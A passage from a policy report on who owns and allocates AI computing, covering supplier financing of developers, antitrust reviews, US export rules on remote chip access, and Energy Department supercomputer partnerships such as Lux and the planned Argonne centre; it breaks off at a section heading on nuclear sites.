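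The same deals would concentrate the use of AI computing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers that together have 20% of world compute quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Growth that fast may be impossible to sustain, since suppliers would eventually have little compute left to divert from other users. But over the next year or two, use will most likely become more concentrated while ownership spreads somewhat beyond the five hyperscalers.

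Calculating ownership shares for the end of 2026 by the method used for 2025 would test half of that forecast. This would require a breakdown of Broadcom's deliveries between Google and Anthropic, and Nvidia would have to disclose which customers it counts as hyperscale. In the data on who uses AI computing, the largest gap after China is how much of Google's computing goes to DeepMind. The 90% range for DeepMind's use spans 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate of Anthropic's total use. Google could close this gap by publishing the percentage of its computing that DeepMind uses.

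## Who decides which developers get chips and cloud capacity

Cloud suppliers own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to tell which developers get them. Foundries and memory makers commit their production lines well in advance, chip designers divide the finished chips among buyers, and cloud owners divide capacity among tenants. Many foreign buyers also need a US government licence.

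### From the foundry to the tenant

Chip designers commit money long before a chip exists. In October 2025, Nvidia had about $50 billion of obligations to buy components and production capacity, close to its revenue for three months. That same month, SK Hynix told investors that customers had already reserved its memory output for 2026. A new designer with a better chip could therefore have made very few of them unless an established buyer gave up its reserved supply.

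Nvidia then chooses among its buyers. At the prices it set, it had more orders than it could fill, so it needed another way to ration chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that was not ready. That policy favours buyers who already have buildings and power. Personal access may help too. Oracle's Larry Ellison said later that year that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for chips over dinner.

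Cloud owners prefer tenants who commit early and for years. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For a small developer, even a modest lease is a serious commitment. Epoch AI cites a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis that put an H100 on a long contract at $1.30 an hour in August 2025. A thousand of them for three years would cost

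1,000 × 8,760 hours × 3 × $1.30 ≈ $34 million,

and the owner would want some assurance that the tenant could still pay in the third year.

Large buyers that needed chips quickly have since paid far more. In June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent at least 110,000 Nvidia chips from it for $920 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. That is up to $11.50 per chip-hour, about three and a half times the 2025 survey's $3.30 for a GB200. The comparison is rough, because either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice and flexible terms usually cost extra. Still, even Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, paid this price for what it called "bridge capacity".

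A small buyer can lose out at each of these stages. It cannot reserve memory production, rarely has a large site ready before its rivals, and cannot offer a cloud owner a lease that a bank would lend against. Developers that need several thousand linked chips for a few months probably have the most difficulty, because that is too many chips to rent by the hour and too short a time for an owner who could sign a five-year tenant instead. Few of these refusals are publicly recorded, so it is hard to say how common they are.

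Even Anthropic has had to ration compute. Its share prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that the company doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product after it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

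Chip designers and cloud companies also invest in the developers they supply. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) estimated in March that Microsoft held about 23% of OpenAI and Nvidia about 4%, and that Amazon would hold about 6% if it invested everything it had promised. He put Google's share of Anthropic at about 13%. Estimates of Amazon's share of Anthropic range from 8% to 22%, and Siegler thinks the 8% estimate is wrong.

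Developers that receive these investments often agree to buy services from the investor. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

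Some of the investment therefore returns to the supplier as revenue. Suppose a supplier invests I, the developer spends a fraction s of that money with the supplier, and the supplier keeps a margin m on its sales. The stake then costs the supplier

I × (1 − sm).

If OpenAI spent all of the first $15 billion at Amazon, and Amazon's margin were 40%, the stake would cost Amazon $9 billion. In a shortage, Amazon may not really save the other $6 billion, because it could have sold the same capacity to someone else. In that case, Amazon gets a long commitment from OpenAI and a share in its growth in return for the investment.

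It can also secure a customer for the supplier's own chips. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic may have been using around 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Without Anthropic, Amazon would have found it much harder to show that its chips could train a leading model.

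To win OpenAI as a customer, AMD gave it the right in October 2025 to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing. The right depended on OpenAI buying six gigawatts of AMD chips and on AMD's share price meeting certain targets. A supplier can also invest by providing compute, as Microsoft did in OpenAI's early years in return for a share of future profits.

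Guarantees require no cash up front. In September 2025 Nvidia promised to buy unsold capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. It has also given a guarantee for an AI campus in Ohio. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of a small cloud company's obligations at a site belonging to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, and received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares. Lenders finance young cloud companies more readily with such backing, so guarantors have considerable influence over which ones can grow. Nvidia has since gone further with a $500 billion capital initiative, which *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes as part of a case for treating compute as infrastructure.

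### What competition authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three of these partnerships in a January 2025 staff report: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. It had ordered all five companies to provide documents. The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. They had also gained various rights to be consulted, exercise some control or limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud.

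The staff warned that other developers might find it harder to get compute and skilled engineers, that the partners might find it costly to switch cloud providers, and that the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets unavailable to their competitors. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two Republican commissioners dissented from part of it. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman a few days later.

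Enforcers have mostly been cautious since, and none of the following actions undid a partnership. The FTC's broader investigation of Microsoft, which covers its cloud and AI businesses, continued under Ferguson. In March 2025 the Justice Department, which had won a case against Google over its search monopoly, dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. The same month, the UK's competition authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. In November 2025 the European Commission began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers.

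Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, and the two companies have loosened the terms at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| | 2023 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may rent compute | Microsoft | Anywhere, with $250 billion promised to Microsoft | Anywhere, with Microsoft as primary partner |
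| Where outside developers may buy direct access to its models | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's cloud unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them, according to OpenAI (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* notes that Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI. But Microsoft gave up the exclusive rights that had worried the FTC's staff, though no regulator had ordered it to. OpenAI needed more compute than one supplier could readily build, and Amazon was offering money as well as chips.

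### Rival chips and rival landlords

The strongest evidence that suppliers compete is that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, for similar peak speed. A developer whose software runs on both can use that gap when negotiating with Nvidia. But rewriting software for a second kind of chip takes skilled engineers, so a small team may have to stay with Nvidia whatever the price.

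Newer cloud companies add to the number of sellers, but many depend on the same few customers. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. CoreWeave is therefore a real alternative to the hyperscalers for OpenAI, but much less so for a startup looking for spare chips. It also buys its main input, AI chips, from Nvidia, which is one of its shareholders.

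SpaceX began renting out computing capacity by accident. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, it had built the Colossus sites to train Grok, its own model, but had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between sites and mismatched chips. By November, rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk had warned that renting out compute might pay better than developing new AI capabilities.

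Anthropic now depends heavily on SpaceX, a competitor. Its payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. *SpaceX lands major AI computing contracts with Anthropic, Google* (Tekin, 2026) reports that the original lease let either side leave on 90 days' notice, and that Musk said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back for its own use. If that clause still applies and SpaceX ended the lease, Anthropic could be short of compute for 9 to 15 months, assuming it needed its usual 12 to 18 months to arrange a replacement.

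SpaceX would give up a large part of its income by doing this. Anthropic nevertheless warns investors in its prospectus that cloud companies with their own models could favour those models in pricing or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Export licences and rented chips

Export controls let the US government block a sale even when every private seller is willing to make it. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 it extended the restriction to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, but did not clearly forbid them from renting chips in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of advanced chips, many of them to serve Chinese tenants, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys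 a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced US chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has its chips needs permission before switching them to such a tenant. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined compute of linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one tenant's work between them.

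BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Just over four of Nvidia's standard GB200 racks would reach the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s about 14 years at the efficiency assumed earlier. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments and some customer service, but not for training a frontier model.

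Exporters have to investigate their customers' customers. If a data centre will not disclose enough about who owns or controls its tenants, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Compute used only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

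The rule also affects buyers with no Chinese tenants. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule makes smuggling harder, but it also gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local cloud companies.

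Its legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which surprised companies that had built data centres on the understanding that the rentals were allowed.

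### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is among the most exposed because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. It normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, say that if it loses all its foreign capacity, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more, and its next flagship could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

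Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The chip rule cannot be the whole reason, because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such blocking mainly delays smaller updates, while limits on rented compute affect the long training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

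Nobody can measure the rule's effect yet, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence and BIS will decide each case separately. If it approves most applications, the rule will mainly give Washington a list of who rents what computing capacity. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that companies that only build applications have noticed little effect so far, because few of them train their own models.

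### Bills on priority and tracking

Congress may soon write some of this into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which still has to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access could also give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines.

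Support for tighter controls grew after allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. Nvidia now says it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's software for locating chips. This could satisfy American auditors, but it would also show Nvidia in detail where its customers' chips are.

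Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposes attaching the bills to the defence act because he thinks they would harm the American chip industry. His argument has some force because controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and executives at Tencent and Alibaba already expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips. The strength of the argument depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips.

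None of the three bills would determine which American companies get chips. The GAIN AI Act came closer because it would have let American buyers purchase advanced chips before sellers could offer them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress removed it from the 2025 defence act. It would have helped small American developers only if the hyperscalers had not bought the freed chips first.

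### How much power chip owners have

*An update on AI's most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent chips, at $105 billion by August 2026, three and a half times the figure at the start of the year. Owning chips did not give SpaceX a comparable position, and it earned more from its competitors than from its own models. An owner has the most power when it can refuse a tenant and easily find another use for the chips. Developers with a leading model and several possible suppliers can bargain hard, because having them as tenants makes a new data centre worth building.

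They gain that position partly by taking on a great deal of risk. Tom's Hardware puts the total for Anthropic's compute contracts at roughly $800 billion. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualised revenue in the second quarter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A company cannot do the same if investors do not trust it with such obligations.

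Companies in China owned at most about 13% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips. Yet since January 2026 the best openly released models, many of them Chinese, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This might suggest that chips matter less, but Epoch AI finds a wider gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open models.

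Besides using their own chips, Chinese developers rented American chips abroad. Anthropic also says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its gains. Its fear that the time between its releases would double suggests that rented chips mattered a good deal. That fear also suggests that a government able to cut off every large supplier at once has more power over a developer than any single chip owner does.

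How long that power lasts depends on Huawei, whose chips Zhipu and DeepSeek are already using to build training systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. If either developer produces a near-frontier model without any Nvidia chips, a US export licence will matter much less to the next Chinese developer.

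## National laboratory supercomputers: who pays and who gets the time

The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers, and researchers who publish their results can win time on them without paying. A large enough public system would give scientists an alternative to the companies that own most AI chips. But the department now wants suppliers to help pay for its new AI machines in return for part of the computing time. The first machine on these terms, Lux at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026. The half of Lux that serves public research provides about 0.3% as much computing as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

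### Two ways to pay for a machine

Under the older model, Congress provides the money, the department buys the machine and scientists compete for time on it. Laboratories measure that time in node-hours, a node being one server. On Summit, Oak Ridge's leading machine in 2019, most of the time went to projects that had won a competitive review. A discretionary programme gave out about 10% of the hours, typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours per project, according to OLCF's *getting started*. (OLCF is the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's largest computers.)

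Under the newer co-investment model, the Department of Energy hosts the computers, companies provide the machines and the capital, and both share the computing power, according to an official cited in Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The official expected many more such deals.

The Department of Energy still uses the older model. A timeline in its *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) labels only three machines as partnerships: Lux, and the planned Equinox and Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Several others, including Lux's larger successor, Discovery, appear without that label. NNSA (2026), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, has announced two machines for Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) with Nvidia chips. It does not mention a share of computing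 time for either company.

Whether co-investment saves public money depends on two fractions. If the department pays a fraction p of a machine's full cost, including electricity and staff, and gets a fraction s of the time, then each public hour costs

p ÷ s

times what it would have cost had the department bought the whole machine. With half the time, a department that pays 30% of the cost gets its hours at a 40% discount. If it pays 60%, it would have done better to buy a smaller machine of its own.

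### Lux

The public knows how computing time on Lux is divided, but not how its cost is. Bloomberg's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. Neither the cost of Lux alone nor AMD's part of it can be worked out from that figure. HPE, which built Lux, contributed $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

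The machine has just over 500 servers with eight AMD MI355X chips each, or about 4,030 chips. OLCF gives its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 20 exaflops, which is 20 million trillion operations a second. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives

20,000,000 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 10,100 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were about 170 times Lux's total. At full speed, they could do a year of Lux's work in a little over two days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Lux for nearly 13 months, or its public half for more than two years. Lux can train specialised scientific models, but no university could use it to check a frontier developer's work by repeating it.

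Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what its servers would deliver running nonstop. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, and three of its projects have received time so far. One is building AI agents to help design fusion power plants that operators can inspect and maintain. Another produces custom models for materials problems, such as the internal structure of 3D-printed alloys. The third forecasts river flow and temperature weeks to years ahead for power plants in the Tennessee Valley.

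Accounts of the other half differ slightly. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Oak Ridge, it will be available to AMD. OLCF describes it as paid access for public and private partners, with AMD using time for development and testing and offering some of it to others. Both accounts can be true if AMD controls the paid half. It is unclear whether AMD pays for its own hours like any other customer or receives them as the return on its investment.

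Outside customers must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months. The paid half comes to 875,000 node-hours in that time, so it has room for five customers at most, even if AMD uses none of it. They pay the department's user-facility rate, which OLCF does not put in dollars. At the price of an H100 on a long contract in August 2025, allowing for the MI355X's higher speed, the minimum would cost

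175,000 × 8 chips × 2.53 × $1.30 ≈ $4.6 million.

A startup with that much money could run 3,200 linked chips for 18 days in total, spread over half a year. Private cloud companies are least willing to sell large blocks of chips for short periods, so the paid half of Lux may help a few small developers more than its size suggests. A university group without a Genesis award or several million dollars gets no time on Lux.

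### Argonne's larger plans

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two much bigger machines in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and arrive in the first half of 2026. Solstice would have 100,000 and become the largest AI supercomputer at any of the department's laboratories, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). E&E News reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* that the department gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice.

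NVIDIA (2025) advertised 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox combined, or 20,000 trillion operations a second per chip, about four times the 8-bit speed of a GB200. The figure probably uses 4-bit arithmetic and counts a shortcut that skips zeros, so comparing it with Lux's 20 exaflops would be misleading. If the chips match the GB200, Solstice would have about 253,000 H100-equivalents and Equinox about 25,000. That would give Solstice 25 times the computing capacity of Lux and about 15% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Solstice's computing equipment would draw about 210 megawatts.

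Neither machine seems close to that. Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both as "in the planning stages", and *Genesis Mission*, from ALCF, the Argonne computing facility that would run them, describes them as still in early development. In AMD's announcement of Lux's opening on 16 November 2026, Oak Ridge's head of computing called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission, so Equinox had almost certainly missed its date by several months.

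In July 2026 Argonne asked companies, universities and others how to build, finance and run a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its campus. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center would have about 100,000 chips, supplied by Nvidia as "anchor partner". Argonne wants most of the funding to be private, and estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion in private money within 18 months.

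The centre is probably Solstice in a new form, or a building to house it, since the campus, the supplier and the number of chips are the same. Neither Argonne nor the department has clearly confirmed this. If it is the same project, Argonne was still looking for a builder and investors nine months after the government announced the machine. The request is for one or more infrastructure partners, so Oracle's role is also unclear. If the two are separate, Argonne is planning for about 200,000 chips and has not secured financing for half of them.

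Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that partners could use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve capacity in future years. Argonne did not say how much partners could reserve or how much would be left for public research. It asked respondents to suggest how to govern the centre, how to allocate its time, and how a consortium of universities and medical centres might get access.

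Investors will care a great deal about the public share, because the paying tenants have to cover the cost of the free hours. Suppose that $6 billion pays for all 100,000 chips and investors want it back within five years, without interest. If the centre sold every hour, it would need to charge

$6 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours × 100,000 chips) ≈ $1.37 per chip-hour.

If half the hours were free to public researchers, tenants would have to pay $2.74 an hour. A GB200 on a long contract rented for about $3.30 an hour in August 2025, which would leave 56 cents for electricity, staff, interest and idle time. Giving public researchers half the hours, as on Lux, therefore looks barely affordable at 2025 prices. Giving them a quarter looks fairly comfortable, since tenants would have to pay only $1.83 an hour. But the $6 billion is a minimum and may not cover all the chips.

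Replies were due on 21 August, and Argonne does not appear to have chosen a builder since. One reply came from the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organisations. CASC (2026) asks for an affordable tier for academic users, including students and people at smaller universities, and for groups of small institutions to be able to reserve capacity together. It also wants Argonne to treat accounts, training and user support as core infrastructure. CASC's members provide such services and might win some of the work, but the point is sound, because a university without specialists on its staff could have a right to time at Argonne and still be unable to use it.

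| | Government-bought machine | Lux | Planned Argonne centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Congress | Department, AMD and HPE | Private investors |
| Public share of time | Nearly all | Half | Undecided |
| Other users | A few paying customers | AMD and paying partners | Partners that co-fund, sponsor or reserve |
| Who chooses the other users | Laboratory | Largely AMD | Undecided |
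| Approximate H100-equivalents | Varies | 10,100 | 253,000 |

The department also leases land for commercial data centres, but those leases do not reserve a fixed share of the computing for scientists.

### Federal commitments and relabelled money

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the Genesis Mission, whose stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The mission includes new machines and two parts of the research platform that Trump's order called for. The American Science Cloud is to link the laboratories' computers and data, and a consortium of laboratory teams builds shared AI models and tools.

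The order came without new money, but in July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described federal commitments from more than 15 agencies. A commitment can be existing money that an agency has redirected or renamed, as some earlier Genesis funding was. In December 2025 the department presented $320 million of research funding as investment in the mission, including $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001.

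Scientists worry that Genesis is taking money from basic research, but Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In principle, the dispute is easy to settle by comparing what each research programme spent before the mission with what it spends now on the same kind of work, whatever it is called. If fusion modelling or materials science received as much as before and Genesis projects were funded in addition, Gil would be right.

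The department's $293 million call for proposals is the clearest case of money going to researchers. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. Twelve large projects received $159 million, more than half of the total. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil said in November that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and had 297 projects under way.

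Large teams had to include a private partner. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the first 278 awards involved more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations. Companies may have received only a small part of the money, since many joined to provide software or equipment. Still, the rule gives them influence over which large projects can apply, because a good proposal that interests no company would have to seek support elsewhere.

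### Gifts from suppliers

The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to match companies with researchers and arrange agreements between them. By July it had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

Members' pledges have grown quickly. The Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in July, in computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in October. In November Gil put partners' contributions at $2.5 billion, less than the sum of the two, so the earlier totals must overlap or come from different ways of counting.

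Nvidia's $1 billion is the largest pledge. It runs for five years and covers universities, cloud companies that do work for the government, and quantum computing, but Nvidia has not published a breakdown, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. One year's share of the pledge, $200 million, equals about four hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate of its latest quarter. Microsoft's separate $60 million consists of $40 million in credits for researchers to use its cloud over three years and $20 million for engineering and support to help them adopt the cloud.

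If all $2.4 billion of the October pledges went to computing over five years, it would rent about 42,000 H100s at the August 2025 price. That is four times the capacity of Lux and 2.4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The real figure must be lower because part of the sum is software. It would still be a large increase for American scientists, and it would reach them sooner than Solstice.

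Lilly argues that such gifts also lead the next generation of scientists and engineers to build on Nvidia's software. A student who spends five years writing code for one company's chips has a reason to ask for the same chips in their next job. If enough former students do so, the resulting sales cover the cost of the gift.

### What frontier developers give and get

The Department of Energy's public list of partner organisations includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It omits Anthropic, although The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic pledged $150 million in October, the same amount as Google. The list does not give the terms of any partnership.

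Developers mainly offer the laboratories their models, which are better than any a laboratory could train on Lux. But a laboratory that uses them depends on the developer to keep the model available, and it may be unable to repeat an experiment if the model changes. The laboratories can offer decades of measurements, simulations and reactor records, much of which nobody else has. One Genesis project is to digitise eighty years of American nuclear research for a secure database. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the mission as sharing federal data and resources with top AI companies.

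Sharing data does not use it up, so the government could give every qualified developer the same access. That would help small developers most, because they have the least data of their own. An exclusive agreement would have the opposite effect, as would informal access available only to companies with staff at the laboratories. Scientists' use of a model could also be valuable to its developer, because their questions and corrections show where the model fails. A developer allowed to train on them would improve its product with expert help that it could hardly buy.

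MeriTalk reports that teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. This right lets the department use a new reactor design or alloy without paying again, but it does not let a rival company or a university use the invention.

### Sooner, cheaper and more dependent

Lux took nearly 13 months from announcement to opening, about twice as long as promised, though the partners' strongest claim for it is speed. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Reuters that it was the fastest deployment of a computer this size that she had seen. Discovery, announced on the same day as Lux, should arrive in 2028 and start operating in 2029.

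Comparing Lux with Discovery overstates how much time co-investment saves, because Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs chips that were still in development. The department could probably have installed a machine like Lux just as quickly if Congress had given it the money. Equinox also depends on a partnership and on chips already on sale, and it is late. Suppliers offer capital that the department would otherwise have to ask Congress for, which may well save a year or more but doesn't speed up construction.

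The public cannot check the claim about cost until the department publishes its share of the spending on Lux. AMD's contribution also costs the company less than the list price, so a department official who compared offers by list price would overvalue them.

The two laboratories' plans affect dependence on suppliers differently. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Lux lets it test its hardware at scale and improve its software with demanding users. If that makes AMD's chips easier to use, every developer gains a better alternative to Nvidia. The Argonne plans would strengthen Nvidia, which already supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Argonne's present flagship, Aurora, uses Intel chips, so the new centre would also reduce the variety of hardware American scientists use. Lilly adds that Nvidia is supporting seven more systems at Argonne and Los Alamos.

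None of this does much to the concentration of computing among frontier developers. Lux is too small, and even Solstice would be a modest addition for OpenAI or Google. The laboratories matter more for the people whom the market serves badly, such as academic scientists and small companies with a short, large job. How much they get depends on a few terms in the contracts:

- **The public share.** A fixed minimum of hours protects scientists only if it also applies when paying customers want more. The contract should say whose jobs stop when part of the machine breaks down.
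- **Who selects the projects.** Independent reviewers can choose work that no company would sponsor. If a supplier or investor has a vote, the public hours may drift towards its own products.
- **A limit for each partner.** A single developer could easily reserve the whole private half of a centre as large as Solstice. This would simplify the financing but exclude smaller tenants.
- **Price.** If the supplier pays less than other customers, it can resell its hours at a profit or undercut them. Published rates would make that visible.
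- **Ownership and exit.** The laboratory needs to keep the machine, or at least the public hours, if a partner goes bankrupt, sells its interest or finds a better use for the chips.
- **Data and software.** Access to laboratory data should be open to other developers on equal terms, and researchers should be free to move their code and trained models to another supplier's machines.

OLCF has published the public share of Lux and the minimum purchase, but not what AMD pays or who would own the machine if the partnership ended. Argonne has not publicly settled any of these terms. It can still ask bidders to compete on them, which will be much harder once one investor has provided most of the $6 billion.

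## AI campuses on federal nuclear sites

The Department of Energy is also opening former nuclear weapons sites to companies that want to build commercial AI data centres. By the end of July 2026 it had found developers for three of them: Portsmouth in Ohio, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth is by far the largest, and OpenAI has leased almost all of its planned capacity for 20 years. No developer at these three sites has announced a share of computing for the government, whereas the public gets half of Lux's time at Oak Ridge.

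### How a site reaches a builder

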